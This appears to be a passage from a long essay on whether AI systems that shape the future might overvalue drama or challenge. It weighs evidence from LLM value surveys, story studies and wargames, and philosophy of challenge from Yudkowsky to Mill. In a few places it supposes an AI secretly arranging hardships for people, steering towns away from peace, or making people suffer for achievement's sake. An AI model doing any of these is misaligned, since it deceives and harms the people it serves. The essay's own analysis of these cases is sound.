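As a group, the models ranked benevolence, security and self-direction highest, and gave less weight to tradition, power and achievement. Security is opposite stimulation in Schwartz's circle of values, so its high rank is some evidence against a taste for danger. It is weaker evidence against a taste for challenge, because the models also ranked self-direction highly, and self-direction covers independent thought and exploration, which fit well with difficult projects a person has chosen. Achievement, in Schwartz's sense, is personal success through showing competence, so its low weight might mean that models care less than people do about accomplishment, or equally that they care less about impressing others.

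These results depend on a model's reports of its "own thoughts", which post-training directly shapes. An assistant trained to be kind and careful will tend to agree with kind and careful answers, but it might not plan a society along the same lines.

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) tested values less directly, by asking for the moral of a story. They took plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, translated each into 14 languages, and collected 588 morals from people in the matching countries. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote morals close in meaning to the human ones, and people who compared the two tended to prefer the models' versions. But the models' morals varied much less between languages and concentrated on a narrower set of widely shared values.

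One person gave the moral of a Korean novel as "Fate always finds you." GPT-4o's morals included "Self-sacrifice can bring great love" and one that put the willingness to sacrifice above survival. Admiring sacrifice is different from wanting occasions for it, and nothing in the study suggests that GPT-4o treats them as the same.

The narrowness may matter more here than any particular moral. A model could answer correctly for the average person and still suit a great many people badly. The size of the effect is a little uncertain because Wu and Piper excluded about 12% of the human morals for looking too much like AI writing, which could exaggerate the difference between people's morals and the models'. They report that restoring the excluded morals did not change their conclusions.

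### Two opposed pressures

A natural guess from this is that text pushes models toward drama and post-training pushes them toward placidity. There is more evidence for the effect of post-training.

In a wargame run by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons and GPT-4 did not. Tian and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may write happy endings because training on human feedback rewards a positive and helpful manner. Rettberg and Wigers note that developers train models to refuse requests involving harassment, extremism or self-harm, which are the subjects of many novels. Payne thinks that human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a reluctance to escalate that only a deadline could overcome. These three explanations are plausible, but none of those studies compared a model with and without the training. Rivera and colleagues did, and the base model was far more violent, as they had expected. Post-training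 also teaches a model to follow instructions, so part of the gap may come from GPT-4 following the game's instructions better.

Some of the placidity could also come from the training text. Rettberg and Wigers observe that Hallmark's television films have for years had much the same plot as gpt-4o-mini's stories. Models may well have been trained on a great many self-published novels with similar plots. Training text also includes travel brochures and company newsletters, which rarely describe anything terrible.

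There is much less evidence for the first half of the guess. GPT-4-Base's nuclear strikes are close to what chance would produce, and the film study used a finished assistant. The retelling experiment is better evidence, but it shows a bias in what a model keeps from a story it was given.

Another explanation fits about as well. A base model may have no preference of its own and may continue whatever text it is given, so that a thriller gets a murder and a recipe gets an oven temperature. Post-training would then narrow the range of what the model writes, mostly by removing the darker material. On this view, the base model could write drama when the context called for it but had no taste for drama that post-training could suppress.

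An experiment could test whether a language model adds drama or only reproduces the drama in human writing. Researchers could give a base model and its post-trained version the first lines of a thousand ordinary letters and diaries, let them continue each one, and compare the number of disasters in the continuations with the number in the originals. If the base model included more disasters than the writers did, training on text would have pushed it toward drama beyond what the writing contains. If the counts matched, the base model would just be imitating the writing accurately, although quiet days would still be underrepresented in the letters and diaries. A post-trained model that included fewer disasters than the writers did would lean away from drama.

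Even if both pressures exist, they might not cancel out. Post-training could make a model's stories gentle but barely change its sense of what is worth mentioning, and a preserver would use both. The calming effect may not be very secure either. Rivera and colleagues cite research showing that further training can undo a model's safety training fairly easily, and in Payne's games GPT-5.2 lost its restraint when it faced a deadline. Post-training could also overshoot and produce a model that favours too little challenge in people's lives, which would be a distortion too.

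### What a model writes and what it would choose

A model asked for a story has to produce something that will pass as a good story, and this shows little about what it would do with a real town. Crime writers, after all, don't usually want more crime. The village festivals are weak evidence that gpt-4o-mini would choose placid futures, just as a gripping thriller would be weak evidence that it would choose violent ones.

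It's also easy to change what models write. Tian and colleagues improved the suspense of AI stories by about 40% by having the model plan the turning points first. Sui and colleagues closed roughly half the gap in tension between AI stories and the New Yorker's by giving the model a detailed outline of what to hold back and when to reveal it. If a page of instructions can do that, the usual flatness probably comes from habit or lack of skill more than from a settled preference for calm.

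Wargames come closer to a preserver's job, because the model chooses actions and sees their consequences. But it chooses as the leader of Orange, whose goals someone else has written. When a model rates values, it doesn't have to play a role, but it doesn't see any consequences either. Direct choices between described outcomes, like those in section one, seem closest to what a preserver does.

A better test would turn section two's choice between islands into a practical decision. Suppose the model advises two towns that have quarrelled over a river for a century, and both would sign a treaty that changed nothing else about their lives. If the model recommended against the treaty because the quarrel gives the towns a history, that would be much more worrying than even many imaginary nuclear strikes. The test should present the choice in several forms, as a budget, a legal opinion and one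 item in a long list of decisions, because a model that recognises a test of its values may give the answer it has learned to give.

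## The argument that people value challenge for its own sake

An AI that prefers lively futures is mistaken only if people would choose quieter ones. Several writers have argued that people value difficulty for its own sake and would miss it if machines took it away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made this case in 2008 and 2009 in blog essays on what he called "fun theory". *Fun Theory*, an article on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essays, describes the subject as the study of how to design for fun in a future society. Philosophers had already reached similar conclusions by asking why people play games and why achievements matter.

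### Fun theory

Yudkowsky starts from the common prediction that machines will do all the work and people will play computer games. Good games contain difficult tasks, so somebody will write programs that take over when a player gets stuck. It would then be simpler to make the games easier, and simplest of all to sell a screen that displays "YOU WIN" forever. If players wanted only to win, this would be the best game ever made. It is obviously worthless, so players must also want something from playing the game.

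In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his summary of the series, Yudkowsky advises anyone imagining a better world to make room for good challenges by clearing away drudgery, instead of abolishing work. The challenges have to be real. In his example of a foot race, the other runners must exist, losing must be possible, and a win must come from the runner's own strength and will instead of a button marked "Win".

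Some difficult tasks are not worth keeping, though. Suppose a scientist has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, learning a great deal and making friends, when an alien superintelligence offers a finished cure for thirty dollars. Yudkowsky thinks the scientist should take it, because one patient's suffering outweighs any fun in solving the problem. Curing cancer is worth doing for the result, but Yudkowsky wants the long-run future to have goals that are also good to pursue.

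A good challenge also teaches something. *Complex Novelty* (2008) discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has altered his own mind so that carving table legs enthrals him. He has made 162,329 of them. Peer is perfectly satisfied, but Yudkowsky finds the scene horrifying, because Peer learned nothing from the latest leg that he hadn't learned from the earlier ones.

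A Rubik's Cube does better, at least the first time. Beginners discover that some sequences of moves swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, an idea that is useful well beyond the puzzle. A second cube may still be hard, but the solver learns less from it. Learning therefore uses up fun, but it also makes new fun possible, because problems that were out of reach become solvable, though still very hard. Yudkowsky expects the supply of new fun to outlast anyone's capacity for it, provided that minds keep growing. Part of his evidence is that no single program can compute, for every program size, the longest running time among programs of that size that eventually stop. He calls this suggestive, not conclusive.

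Valuing challenge for its own sake does not justify a taste for drama. In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky lists some of the greatest stories, from the *Iliad* to *The Godfather*, and notes that they are all tragic. Yet few readers feel that their own lives are emptier without mortal danger, so the best story and the best life must meet different standards. Still, stories in which everything goes right are painful to read, and Yudkowsky wonders whether living such a life would be painful too. One possible explanation is that these stories lack striving, which requires neither disaster nor pain. Yudkowsky suggests that somebody could test this.

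### Games and achievements

Bernard Suits, whose definition of a game came up in section two, described a future without work in *The Grasshopper* (1978). In *Games and the Good* (2006), a pair of papers by Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, Hurka breaks Suits's definition into three parts. A game has a goal that makes sense outside the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the easiest way to reach that goal, such as carrying the ball there. The players willingly accept those rules because without them there would be no game. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses an inefficient method, but he isn't playing a game, because he would switch if he could. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) reprints, Suits remarks that adding needless obstacles looks decidedly irrational anywhere except in a game.

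In Suits's utopia, people get whatever they want by wishing for it. Nobody has to do anything as a means to something else, so Suits expects everyone to play games. He concludes that game-playing is the highest good. Some of the games would look like today's jobs. One character could order houses by telepathy but builds them by carpentry, because that takes more skill.

Hurka thinks "highest" goes too far but agrees that good games are worth playing for their own sake, because difficult activities are good in themselves. Hurka argues that tying a shoelace isn't an achievement unless a disability makes it hard, and that building a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale. Hurka also uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user the feeling of doing anything. A user may feel that they are climbing Everest without climbing it.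 Hurka infers that a good life includes really achieving goals in the world, and that achievements are worth more when they require coordinating many smaller goals.

A simple model makes this precise. Each goal that a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal achieved as a means to it. If goal *i* has *m<sub>i</sub>* goals beneath it, the total is

$$V = \sum_i (1 + m_i)$$

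In Hurka's model, a project might have one main goal, two intermediate goals that serve it, and two small goals that serve each of those. The four small goals are worth 1 each, the intermediate goals 3 each and the main goal 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated goals would be worth only 7. If the main goal fails at the last moment, the project is still worth 10, and if a button had delivered the main goal directly, that goal would have been worth 1. Hurka admits that the numbers are artificial, but the model explains how having goals that serve other goals can make a project both hard and valuable, since every extra step is another place to fail. The model doesn't cover brute strength, and Hurka is unsure why people admire weightlifting more than pie-eating contests.

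Gwen Bradford puts more emphasis on effort. In *Featured Philosop-her*, a summary of her book *Achievement*, Bradford (2016) describes an achievement as a difficult process, competently carried out, that ends in some product. The product can be worthless. Being on top of Everest has no value in itself, and somebody who got there by helicopter would have achieved nothing. For Bradford, the value comes from exercising capacities characteristic of human beings. Difficult tasks exercise the will, and doing them competently exercises reason.

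Bradford's best evidence may be hobbies. People bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, and leisure is when people do things for their own sake. So their choices suggest they think some difficulty is worth having.

### The argument in premises

Together, fun theory and the philosophers' accounts give an argument with four premises:

1. People enjoy difficult activities and respect those who do them well, even when there is an easier way to get the same result.
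2. They do so partly because they value the challenge itself, and not only the pleasure, skill or esteem it brings.
3. Challenge would keep this value in a world where machines could meet every need, so that nothing important depended on human effort.
4. A good future contains what people value for its own sake.

If all four are true, a good future contains challenge, even if machines could spare people all of it.

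Premise 1 is hard to deny. Hurka points out that hockey players have received the highest level of the Order of Canada. Britain has also knighted footballers for playing a game. Bradford concedes that people generally try to avoid difficulty, but the premise is only that they welcome some of it. Experiments on effort can measure how much difficulty people welcome.

Premise 4 needs two qualifications. First, people might decide on reflection that they would be better off without something they now value, and LessWrong gives bloodlust as an example. Second, a future can contain challenge without imposing it on everyone. LessWrong lists challenge alongside love, pleasure, beauty and learning, and warns against maximising a single value. Wanting a quiet life with a garden is consistent with fun theory, as long as people who want challenge can have it.

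### An end or only a means

If challenge were only a means to something else, machines might supply that thing more efficiently. For example, a drug could provide the satisfaction, or an implant the skills. Premise 2 implies that people would lose something by accepting these substitutes.

The obvious rival explanation is that people climb mountains simply because they like how it feels. The experience machine is only a partial reply. It suggests that people want contact with reality, but not that they want difficulty, since someone who reaches the summit by helicopter is really there too. A review of Bradford's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews offers a closer comparison, between a person who writes a dissertation and one who gets the same knowledge from a magic pill. The reviewer thinks that the writer has something extra, the value of the achievement. That seems right, but the comparison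 doesn't isolate this value, because the writer may also have had more fun and will certainly get more credit.

A cleaner test would hold the other benefits fixed by telling climbers that the flight would be just as enjoyable, leave them just as fit and impress their friends just as much. Some would surely still walk, but this is only an intuition, and it's difficult to say what mistake those who chose the flight would be making.

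Some philosophers of games think that the value of games lies in something other than difficulty. C. Thi Nguyen emphasises the beauty players find in their own actions, such as the elegance of a good move. Hurka (2022) replies that these experiences are worth having but doubts that they explain as much of the value of games as difficult achievement does.

Tasioulas thinks that play matters more than achievement. Ridge (2021) reviews the dispute in *Games and the Good Life* and reports some of Tasioulas's examples, including a pensioner's weekly bingo and factory workers kicking a ball about at lunch, in which nobody is striving for much. Tasioulas suspects that Hurka is defending games in the spirit of the work ethic. Ridge himself thinks that play sometimes explains why an achievement in a game is valuable, and that the achievement sometimes adds to the value of the play.

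Some achievements also seem better for being easy. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji 2018) argues that effortlessness is sometimes part of what makes a highly skilled performance valuable. The Notre Dame reviewer imagines a poet who writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration, without much practice or any strain. On Bradford's account, the value comes from actually exercising the will, which this poet barely does, so it would not help her to reply that most writers would find such poems very hard to write. *On Being Difficult* (von Kriegstein 2019) also rejects Bradford's view that difficulty is a matter of how much intense effort a task takes.

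So premise 2 is plausible but probably too narrow. People seem to value doing things themselves and doing them well, which is often, though not always, difficult. The alternatives don't help defend a taste for drama, because an AI that learned to value bingo, elegant moves and effortless poems would have even less reason to leave a border dispute unresolved.

### What boredom shows

Fun theory also uses boredom as evidence that people value novelty. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value, and Yudkowsky uses boredom as an example again in *Value is Fragile*. He defines boredom as a preference for a steady supply of experiences that teach something new. This preference doesn't apply to everything, since people don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking.

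The main objection is that boredom may be just a device for exploration. Any capable agent, whatever its goals, has to divide its time between using the best option it knows and looking for a better one, or it will get stuck with what it already knows. If boredom evolved only to make us explore, it is little or no evidence of what makes life good.

Yudkowsky replies that a pure exploration device would behave differently. Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose an agent knows an activity worth 10 units a day. Trying an unfamiliar one takes a day and yields 5 units on average, but there is a 1 in 20 chance that it will turn out to be worth 12 a day from then on. If *n* days remain after the trial, the expected gain is

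$$\tfrac{1}{20} \times (12 - 10) \times n = 0.1n$$

The trial loses the agent 5 units, so it is worthwhile only if more than 50 days remain. It also stops being worthwhile once the agent has good reason to think nothing better exists. After that, an efficient agent repeats its best activity until the end. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would spend its early years looking for the best method and then use it over and over. Most people would hate to spend eternity on one level of one video game, even if it were the most exciting level possible.

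People can come to value something for its own sake even if it first served another purpose. Sex evolved because it led to reproduction, for example, but people enjoy it with birth control. Similarly, boredom may have evolved because it made people explore, but that doesn't settle whether they now value challenge for its own sake.

This reply shows that the need to explore would not by itself give every agent humanlike boredom, but it's weaker evidence that people value novelty for itself. *In Praise of Boredom* raises the possibility that people tolerate repetition better as they age because they have less time left to use what they discover, which the exploration theory would predict. And a diner who doesn't order a favourite dish every night may simply enjoy it less each time.

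Peer's table legs make a better test, because Peer has edited out his boredom and so loses no pleasure. Anyone who would still refuse the edit presumably cares about more than how boredom feels. *Against Against Boredom* considers the objection that disliking boredom doesn't make it bad to be content with it. Its main answer is that getting rid of boredom would improve our feelings but not our well-being. This won't persuade anyone who thinks well-being consists of feelings. One reader commented on *Complex Novelty* that an eternity of proving useless theorems sounded worse than an eternity of pleasure.

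People also seem to differ in how much novelty they want. Commenting on *In Praise of Boredom*, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether it described Yudkowsky's idea of boredom rather than the human one. Hanson wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and want a new car mainly because it shows status. Another reader answered that these lives look repetitive only from a distance. Both could be right about different people, and an AI that inferred everyone's taste for novelty from essays by people who love new ideas would overrepresent those writers' taste.

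*In Praise of Boredom* recognises that there can be too much novelty. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who get bored much more easily than we do. Their civilisation would look "needlessly chaotic" to us, and they would never play one game long enough to get good at it. A preserver that gave eventfulness too much weight would have the same fault and damage the skill that makes challenge worthwhile.

### Difficulty without a purpose

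According to premise 3, challenge keeps its value even when nothing important depends on the outcome. Ridge describes a counterexample from Tasioulas. Joe devotes his life to counting the blades of grass in as many lawns as he can each year. He counts by hand for twelve hours a day, fasts every other day and remembers all the totals. He is ten times as good at it as an amateur would be. The counting gives him a sense of fulfilment but little pleasure. It is difficult and Joe has chosen it freely, but Tasioulas sees almost nothing valuable in it.

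Hurka has a partial answer, because he allows that an achievement may have little value if all the smaller goals within it are of the same repetitive type, as Joe's are. Yudkowsky could make the same complaint about Joe as about Peer. But Tasioulas also imagines Joe counting grass for fun, with other people, and for no more than a week a year. It would then be easier to call Joe's skill an achievement, even though the counting is just as repetitive, so variety can't be the whole explanation. Difficulty seems to need something else that is good, such as play or company, before it adds much value.

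Bradford faces a similar problem with laundry. Washing everything by hand is harder than using a machine, but that seems a poor reason to do it. She replies that the difficulty does give some reason to wash by hand, but other reasons usually outweigh it. There may be better achievements to spend the afternoon on, such as raising children or keeping up friendships. Some people might still take up hand washing as a hobby, as others have taken up baking.

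Another objection to Premise 3 is that a challenge would feel fake if a machine could remove it at any moment. Yudkowsky partly agrees, arguing in *31 Laws of Fun* that offering people a way around a challenge makes it feel less real, even if they refuse. But people still enjoy challenges they could avoid, such as baking bread when they live near a bakery or climbing a mountain they could reach by helicopter. The effect may be stronger for work that people do because others need it. A doctor who learned that a machine could treat every patient better might lose interest in medicine, but a chess player can enjoy a game without being the best player in the world.

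Hurka agrees that something would be missing. He ranks a success with a good result above an equally difficult one without it, so he thinks we should admire Nelson Mandela more than the chess champion Garry Kasparov. People in Suits's utopia could go through all the steps of farming or medicine as a game, but they would never feed or cure anyone. So even if premise 3 is true, challenge would lose some of its value in such a world.

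### How far the argument reaches

The argument gives a preserver good reason to protect skill, novelty and self-direction. The preserver shouldn't do everything for people, even if it could do everything better. *31 Laws of Fun* recommends that people use their own minds and bodies, or tools they understand, and make their own plans instead of following a course set by a more powerful being.

The argument also supports having something at stake, up to a point. A race needs a real chance of losing, and Yudkowsky doesn't want life to be a string of unconnected games without lasting consequences. But the losses should be proportionate to the mistake. In the world *31 Laws of Fun* describes, someone who touches a hot stove might get a painful blister, but nobody would spend the rest of their life in a wheelchair because they looked away for two seconds.

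Whether a good life needs real pain is a separate question. In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky considers the philosopher David Pearce's proposal to abolish suffering and leans toward a milder alternative, in which people still have their hearts broken but no pain is severe enough to destroy them. He isn't sure that this preference is more than fear of a large change.

The argument would justify war, crisis or disaster only if real danger also provided something that safer challenges can't, and if this were worth more than the harm it does. One reader of *Complex Novelty* came close to this view, arguing that if fun comes from overcoming adversity, then people who had mastered nature could find fun only in fighting each other, and we should expect continual violent strife. Another reader replied that the strife needn't be more violent than a game of chess. A game designer added that fun comes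 from learning new skills, and that most games don't threaten the player.

Yudkowsky rejects the extra premise. *Higher Purpose* (2009) asks what altruists would do in a world with no victims left. Yudkowsky says their loss of purpose would be a real loss, but a small one compared with the unhappiness of a mother watching her child die, and that people could still care about friends, family, truth, art and freedom. *31 Laws of Fun* likewise tells writers not to rescue a dull utopia by having a dark lord invade it.

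Bradford's account comes closer to taking the step. Hirji describes Bradford's example of two novelists, Smith and Jones, who write equally good books. Smith has the usual frustrations. Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, struggles with his mental health and finds the writing agonising. Bradford judges Jones's book the greater achievement because it was harder to write. An AI that cared only about achievement, and measured it by difficulty in this way, would have a reason to make novelists suffer.

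But Bradford doesn't say that Jones had the better life, or that anyone should have wished for his losses. She also says that difficulty isn't the most important value and that our obligations to others often outweigh it. We can admire what Jones did after his wife died without thinking that her death was worth it.

Hirji doubts that such hardship always improves even the achievement. She adapts an example from Virginia Woolf, in which a brother and sister in Elizabethan England are equally gifted poets. William gets an education and time to write, and he produces masterpieces, while Judith has housework and a forced marriage, and she manages only some middling sonnets on scraps of paper. On Bradford's view, Judith's achievement has more essential value than William's if she had more to overcome. Hirji finds this hard to accept, because most of Judith's effort went into getting the chance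 to write, while William's went into the poems. Bradford can rightly reply that Judith's determination was remarkable, but it would have been better for her to put it into poetry. Judith's obstacles also fail the test of consent from section two, because she never agreed to face them.

War also comes up in the debate about games, but only as an objection to Suits's definition. Tasioulas argues that the definition would absurdly make a lawful war a game, because armies try to repel an attack while obeying humanitarian rules that forbid some of the most efficient methods. A defender of Suits could answer that armies accept those rules to spare people, not for the sake of the activity the rules make possible. Neither side of this dispute treats war as a good source of challenge.

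The philosophers disagree more about evil goals. A *Book Review* of *Achievement* (2015) notes that Bradford counts some bad deeds as achievements if they took great effort. Hurka mentions the objection that difficulty does not make genocide any better. For anyone who finds this convincing, he offers the weaker claim that difficulty adds value only when the aim is good or neutral, which is enough for his argument about games. The weaker claim would not rule out prolonging an epidemic for the doctors' sake, because their aim is good, but the harm to the patients does rule it out. Hurka also thinks that Suits's utopia, despite what it would lack, could be better overall than any world in which people needed curing.

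*Higher Purpose* suggests that a friendly superintelligence should fix problems like these when fixing them immediately matters more than people fixing them by their own efforts. Cancer clearly qualifies, but closer cases depend on how much weight the machine gives to people's efforts. Suppose a machine has proved a theorem that a thousand mathematicians are happily trying to prove, and nobody needs the answer for anything else. *31 Laws of Fun* warns that telling people truths they haven't worked out for themselves doesn't always help them, so the machine might do well to ask the mathematicians before publishing.

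## Whether contentment is enough

Suppose the mathematicians tell the machine to publish, and then take up gardening. They are happy and don't miss the theorem. According to an old argument, their lives would still lack something. The argument starts from the fact that hardly anyone who reads about an imagined perfect society wants to move there. LessWrong's article on fun theory even claims that no one would want to live in a future of constant peace and rest.

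### The argument from dull utopias

The philosopher William James had this reaction to a real place. In the 1890s he visited Chautauqua, a summer colony on a lake in New York State, and described it in "What Makes a Life Significant", one of the lectures in *Talks To Teachers On Psychology*. The colony had a college, a chorus of seven hundred, soda fountains that never stopped running and every kind of sport. It had no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. James came for a day and stayed for a week. When he left, he was astonished to feel relieved. He caught himself wishing for something savage, even as bad as a massacre, "to set the balance straight again". He decided that Chautauqua lacked danger and strain.

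In "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun", George Orwell, writing as John Freeman (1943), extended the complaint to nearly every happy place in literature. Everyone would like to abolish war, dirt and disease, Orwell writes, but nobody wants to live in the future H. G. Wells imagined without them. The wise horses in *Gulliver's Travels* never quarrel, feel no passion and seem rather glad to die. Writers have described hell convincingly, he says, but have never described a heaven that attracts anyone. But Dickens's Cratchit family do seem happy at Christmas dinner, because for once they have enough to eat.

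Orwell concludes that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't imagine it, except by contrast. Medieval songs about spring were cheerful because spring brought fresh meat and green vegetables after months of salt pork. He compares the inventors of utopias to a man with a toothache who thinks happiness means not having one.

If these reactions are a good guide, contentment leaves out something that people value. It would be a further step to infer that the missing thing is trouble because these places have got rid of it.

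Even the first step is doubtful. James enjoyed Chautauqua while he was there and felt revulsion when he left. His explanation is about what excites "the looker-on at life" and people's need for the *sight* of a struggle. An observer's interest may have little to do with how good the week was for the people at the lake. In *Utopia*, a conversation with Robin Hanson on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard instead thinks James's relief taught him that he really wanted to get out. Hanson points out that people often enjoy holidays in places where they wouldn't want to live. That seems fair to both sides, because James liked the one week he tried, and a lifetime there might well have been too much for him.

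If living happily required contrast, and not just describing happiness, Orwell's point would be more serious, because a world without hardship might become joyless. But people can easily get contrast from being hungry before dinner or cold before a fire. Orwell himself wants a world in which Tiny Tim's tuberculosis would be unthinkable, and he doesn't conclude that anyone should prolong misery for the sake of the relief. He also thinks that making war impossible is a good aim even if nobody can say in detail what peace would be like. He suggests that socialists should aim at human brotherhood, with happiness as a possible by-product.

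### Why descriptions of utopia fail

A place that is dull to read about can still be good to live in. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives three reasons why descriptions of utopia put readers off. They sound dull because they leave out conflict. They sound homogeneous because the author has to pick a particular way of spending the day, and no single way suits most people. They sound alien because readers value more things about their present lives than any author could list. Karnofsky suspects that a description of today's world would have sounded like a nightmare to most people a thousand years ago.

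Only the first of these reasons has anything to do with conflict, and the second could do a lot of damage without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utopia has ten distinctive customs, that 90% of readers like each one, and that liking one has no connection with liking another. The share of readers who like all ten is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

About two readers in three would object to something, although every custom was popular.

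Karnofsky's own survey fits this explanation. He had several hundred people rate descriptions of utopias on a five-point scale, and no description averaged as high as 4. Single features did much better. *Visualizing Utopia* reports that "No one goes hungry" and "there is no violent conflict" both averaged at least 4.5. If readers disliked utopias because they missed the violence, the second should have scored badly. The most popular full description included little about daily life and a lot about people's freedom to do as they liked.

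Respondents may have felt that they ought to approve of peace. And a world without violent conflict could still be full of rivalry and hard work, so the result counts against a taste for danger but not against a taste for challenge. Karnofsky thinks the dullness is partly real. He writes that people find meaning in overcoming challenges, or even just contending with them, and that humour is often at somebody's expense. When he gives the people in one of his imagined futures more equanimity and less jealousy, he admits it starts to sound duller. In *Utopia links*, he recommends television programmes such as *The Great British Baking Show* for a picture of a good future that isn't dull. The contestants compete hard, but their survival isn't at stake.

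Hanson offers a less comfortable explanation in *What Hypocrisy Feels Like*. He argues that people praise utopia in the abstract because it makes them look public-spirited, but recoil from any concrete version because they want to rise above others and a peaceful world gives them few excuses to fight. He cites a study of 87,000 Britons in which income rank predicted life satisfaction, but income itself did not once the researchers controlled for rank. One reader objected that the effect was small. By their estimate, moving up a tenth of the ranking went with less than 2% more satisfaction, so most satisfaction must come from something else.

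If Hanson is right, people want conflict, and utopias lack something people want. But adding conflict would not supply it, because conflict cannot raise people's average rank. In a town of 1,000 people, the average rank is 500.5 whether the town is feuding or at peace. Each person who moves up pushes others down, and a feud also gets people killed. The town could do better by holding many separate contests, such as chess and baking, so that more people could be near the top of something.

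On the podcast, Hanson suggests a simpler reason to distrust these reactions. Any world very different from our own looks wrong from a distance, and people may be able to like it only after living in it. Callard gives the example of grief, where the amount that seems right to us is roughly the amount we are used to. Most of us would be horrified by a society in which widows felt fine the day after the funeral, and also by one in which they were miserable for thirty years.

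The same could be true of drama. Someone who recoils from a town with no crime would presumably also recoil from a town with a murder every week. So the reaction to Chautauqua shows, at most, that people would be reluctant to give up all drama. It doesn't show that they want more than they have now, which is what an AI that overweighted drama would give them.

Distance can also make things look better than they are. Hanson's *Near-Far Summary* describes evidence that people think more abstractly about distant things, and he adds that they are more idealistic about them. That could explain why "peace and plenty" sounds lovely until somebody describes an ordinary day of it.

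Suppose James was right that Chautauqua needed some struggle. Callard imagines the planners taking his advice by throwing everyone into a pit for an hour a day and making them climb out. She doubts that James would be any happier, because a struggle arranged for his benefit would feel fake. Hanson replies that Christians have traditionally accepted a God who puts obstacles in their way for good reasons, so whether a struggle feels fake may depend on who arranges it and whether people can see why. If an AI thought people were too contented and openly arranged hardships for them, the hardships might not work, and if it did so secretly, it would be deceiving the people it was supposed to look after.

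### The habit of finding only pain interesting

Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) suggests that readers are partly to blame if a happy city seems dull. The narrator describes such a city on the day of its summer festival, but keeps stopping for fear that it sounds "goody-goody", and offers to add trains, beer, or an orgy if that would help. The narrator blames a bad habit of thinking that happiness is stupid and that only evil is interesting, and says artists encourage it by refusing to admit how boring pain is.

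The narrator then describes a child locked in a filthy basement, whose misery the happiness of everyone else in Omelas depends on, and asks whether the people of the city are now more credible. Many readers will feel that they are, which is the habit the narrator complained about. The child's own days are extremely dull. It is shut in with a bucket and two mops that frighten it, and hardly anyone comes.

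The story also contains an argument for the other side. The narrator suggests that the citizens' music is poignant, and their kindness to children so great, because they know about the child. Without that knowledge, their happiness might be "vapid". But this is true of Omelas only because the narrator says so, and even there everybody benefits except the child. Some citizens find the bargain intolerable and leave. A writer may need the child in the basement to convince readers that a city is happy, but its residents can be happy without convincing anyone.

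James came to a similar view about himself. On the train to Buffalo, he saw a workman high on the iron frame of a building and realised that he had been looking at life "with the eyes of a remote spectator". He had longed for heroism without noticing how much there was on bridges and freight trains and in cattle-yards, because he recognised it only when it looked the way it does in novels. He concluded that ordinary work already contained the courage and strain he had missed at Chautauqua, not that the world needed more massacres.

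James is still partly a spectator here, since he admired the workman from a passing train, and the man himself might have preferred to work with a safety harness. Later in the lecture, James concludes that a significant life joins an ideal with the effort and courage to pursue it. But he presents this as the standard for earning outsiders' admiration, and he calls inner joy a private matter. A life could therefore fall short of his standard and still be very good for the person living it.

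### The case for a quiet life

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, thought a quiet life was best. He held that pleasure is the good and that its highest form is freedom from bodily pain and mental disturbance. He considered some desires, such as the desire for food, natural and necessary, and usually easy to satisfy. Others, like the desire for fine food, he considered natural but unnecessary, and some, like the desire for fame, empty. Le Guin's narrator sorts goods in much the same way, into the necessary, the harmless extras and the destructive.

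Epicurus also held that once pain has gone, pleasure can vary but cannot increase. If so, an eventful life is no better than an uneventful one without pain, and a dramatic life is usually worse. His rivals the Cyrenaics answered that freedom from pain alone is like being asleep. A character in Plato's *Gorgias* makes an earlier version of this complaint, saying that if people who need nothing are happy, then stones and corpses must be happiest of all. An Epicurean can reply that a stone feels nothing, while an untroubled person enjoys friends, conversation and being alive. This is a good reply to the point about stones, but it's harder to believe that an untroubled person who falls in love gains only variety.

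In *On a Certain Blindness in Human Beings*, the lecture before the one on Chautauqua, James himself gives one of the best descriptions of a contented life. He takes it from the naturalist W. H. Hudson, who spent most of a winter in Patagonia. Every morning Hudson went back to a grey, empty plain, carrying a gun although there was nothing to shoot. He rode slowly for hours and rested at noon in the same clump of trees. He hardly had a thought all day, and he was elated. By the definitions in section two, those days had almost no drama, eventfulness, challenge or stakes. James remarks that a spectator would see them as a tale in which nothing happens.

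However, a winter is only a short part of a life, and many people would have gone home after the first morning. John Stuart Mill allows for this in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He says the two main ingredients of a satisfied life are tranquillity and excitement, and that many people manage with mostly one of them. With enough tranquillity, they can be content with very little pleasure, and with enough excitement, they can put up with a good deal of pain. The two also go well together, because a long spell of either makes people want the other. Mill thinks only the very lazy never want excitement after a rest, and only people whose need for excitement has become a disease find the rest afterwards dull. On this account, it was not paradoxical for James to want something else after seven calm days.

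In his *Autobiography*, Mill recalls asking himself at 20 whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realised that he would not, and he became severely depressed. He came to fear that once everyone was free and comfortable and nobody had to struggle, the pleasures of life would stop being pleasures. Wordsworth's poems helped him recover by persuading him that there was real and permanent happiness in quiet contemplation, which everyone could share and which didn't depend on struggle. One man's recovery proves little, but Mill's carries some weight because he had felt the force of the argument from dull utopias so strongly.

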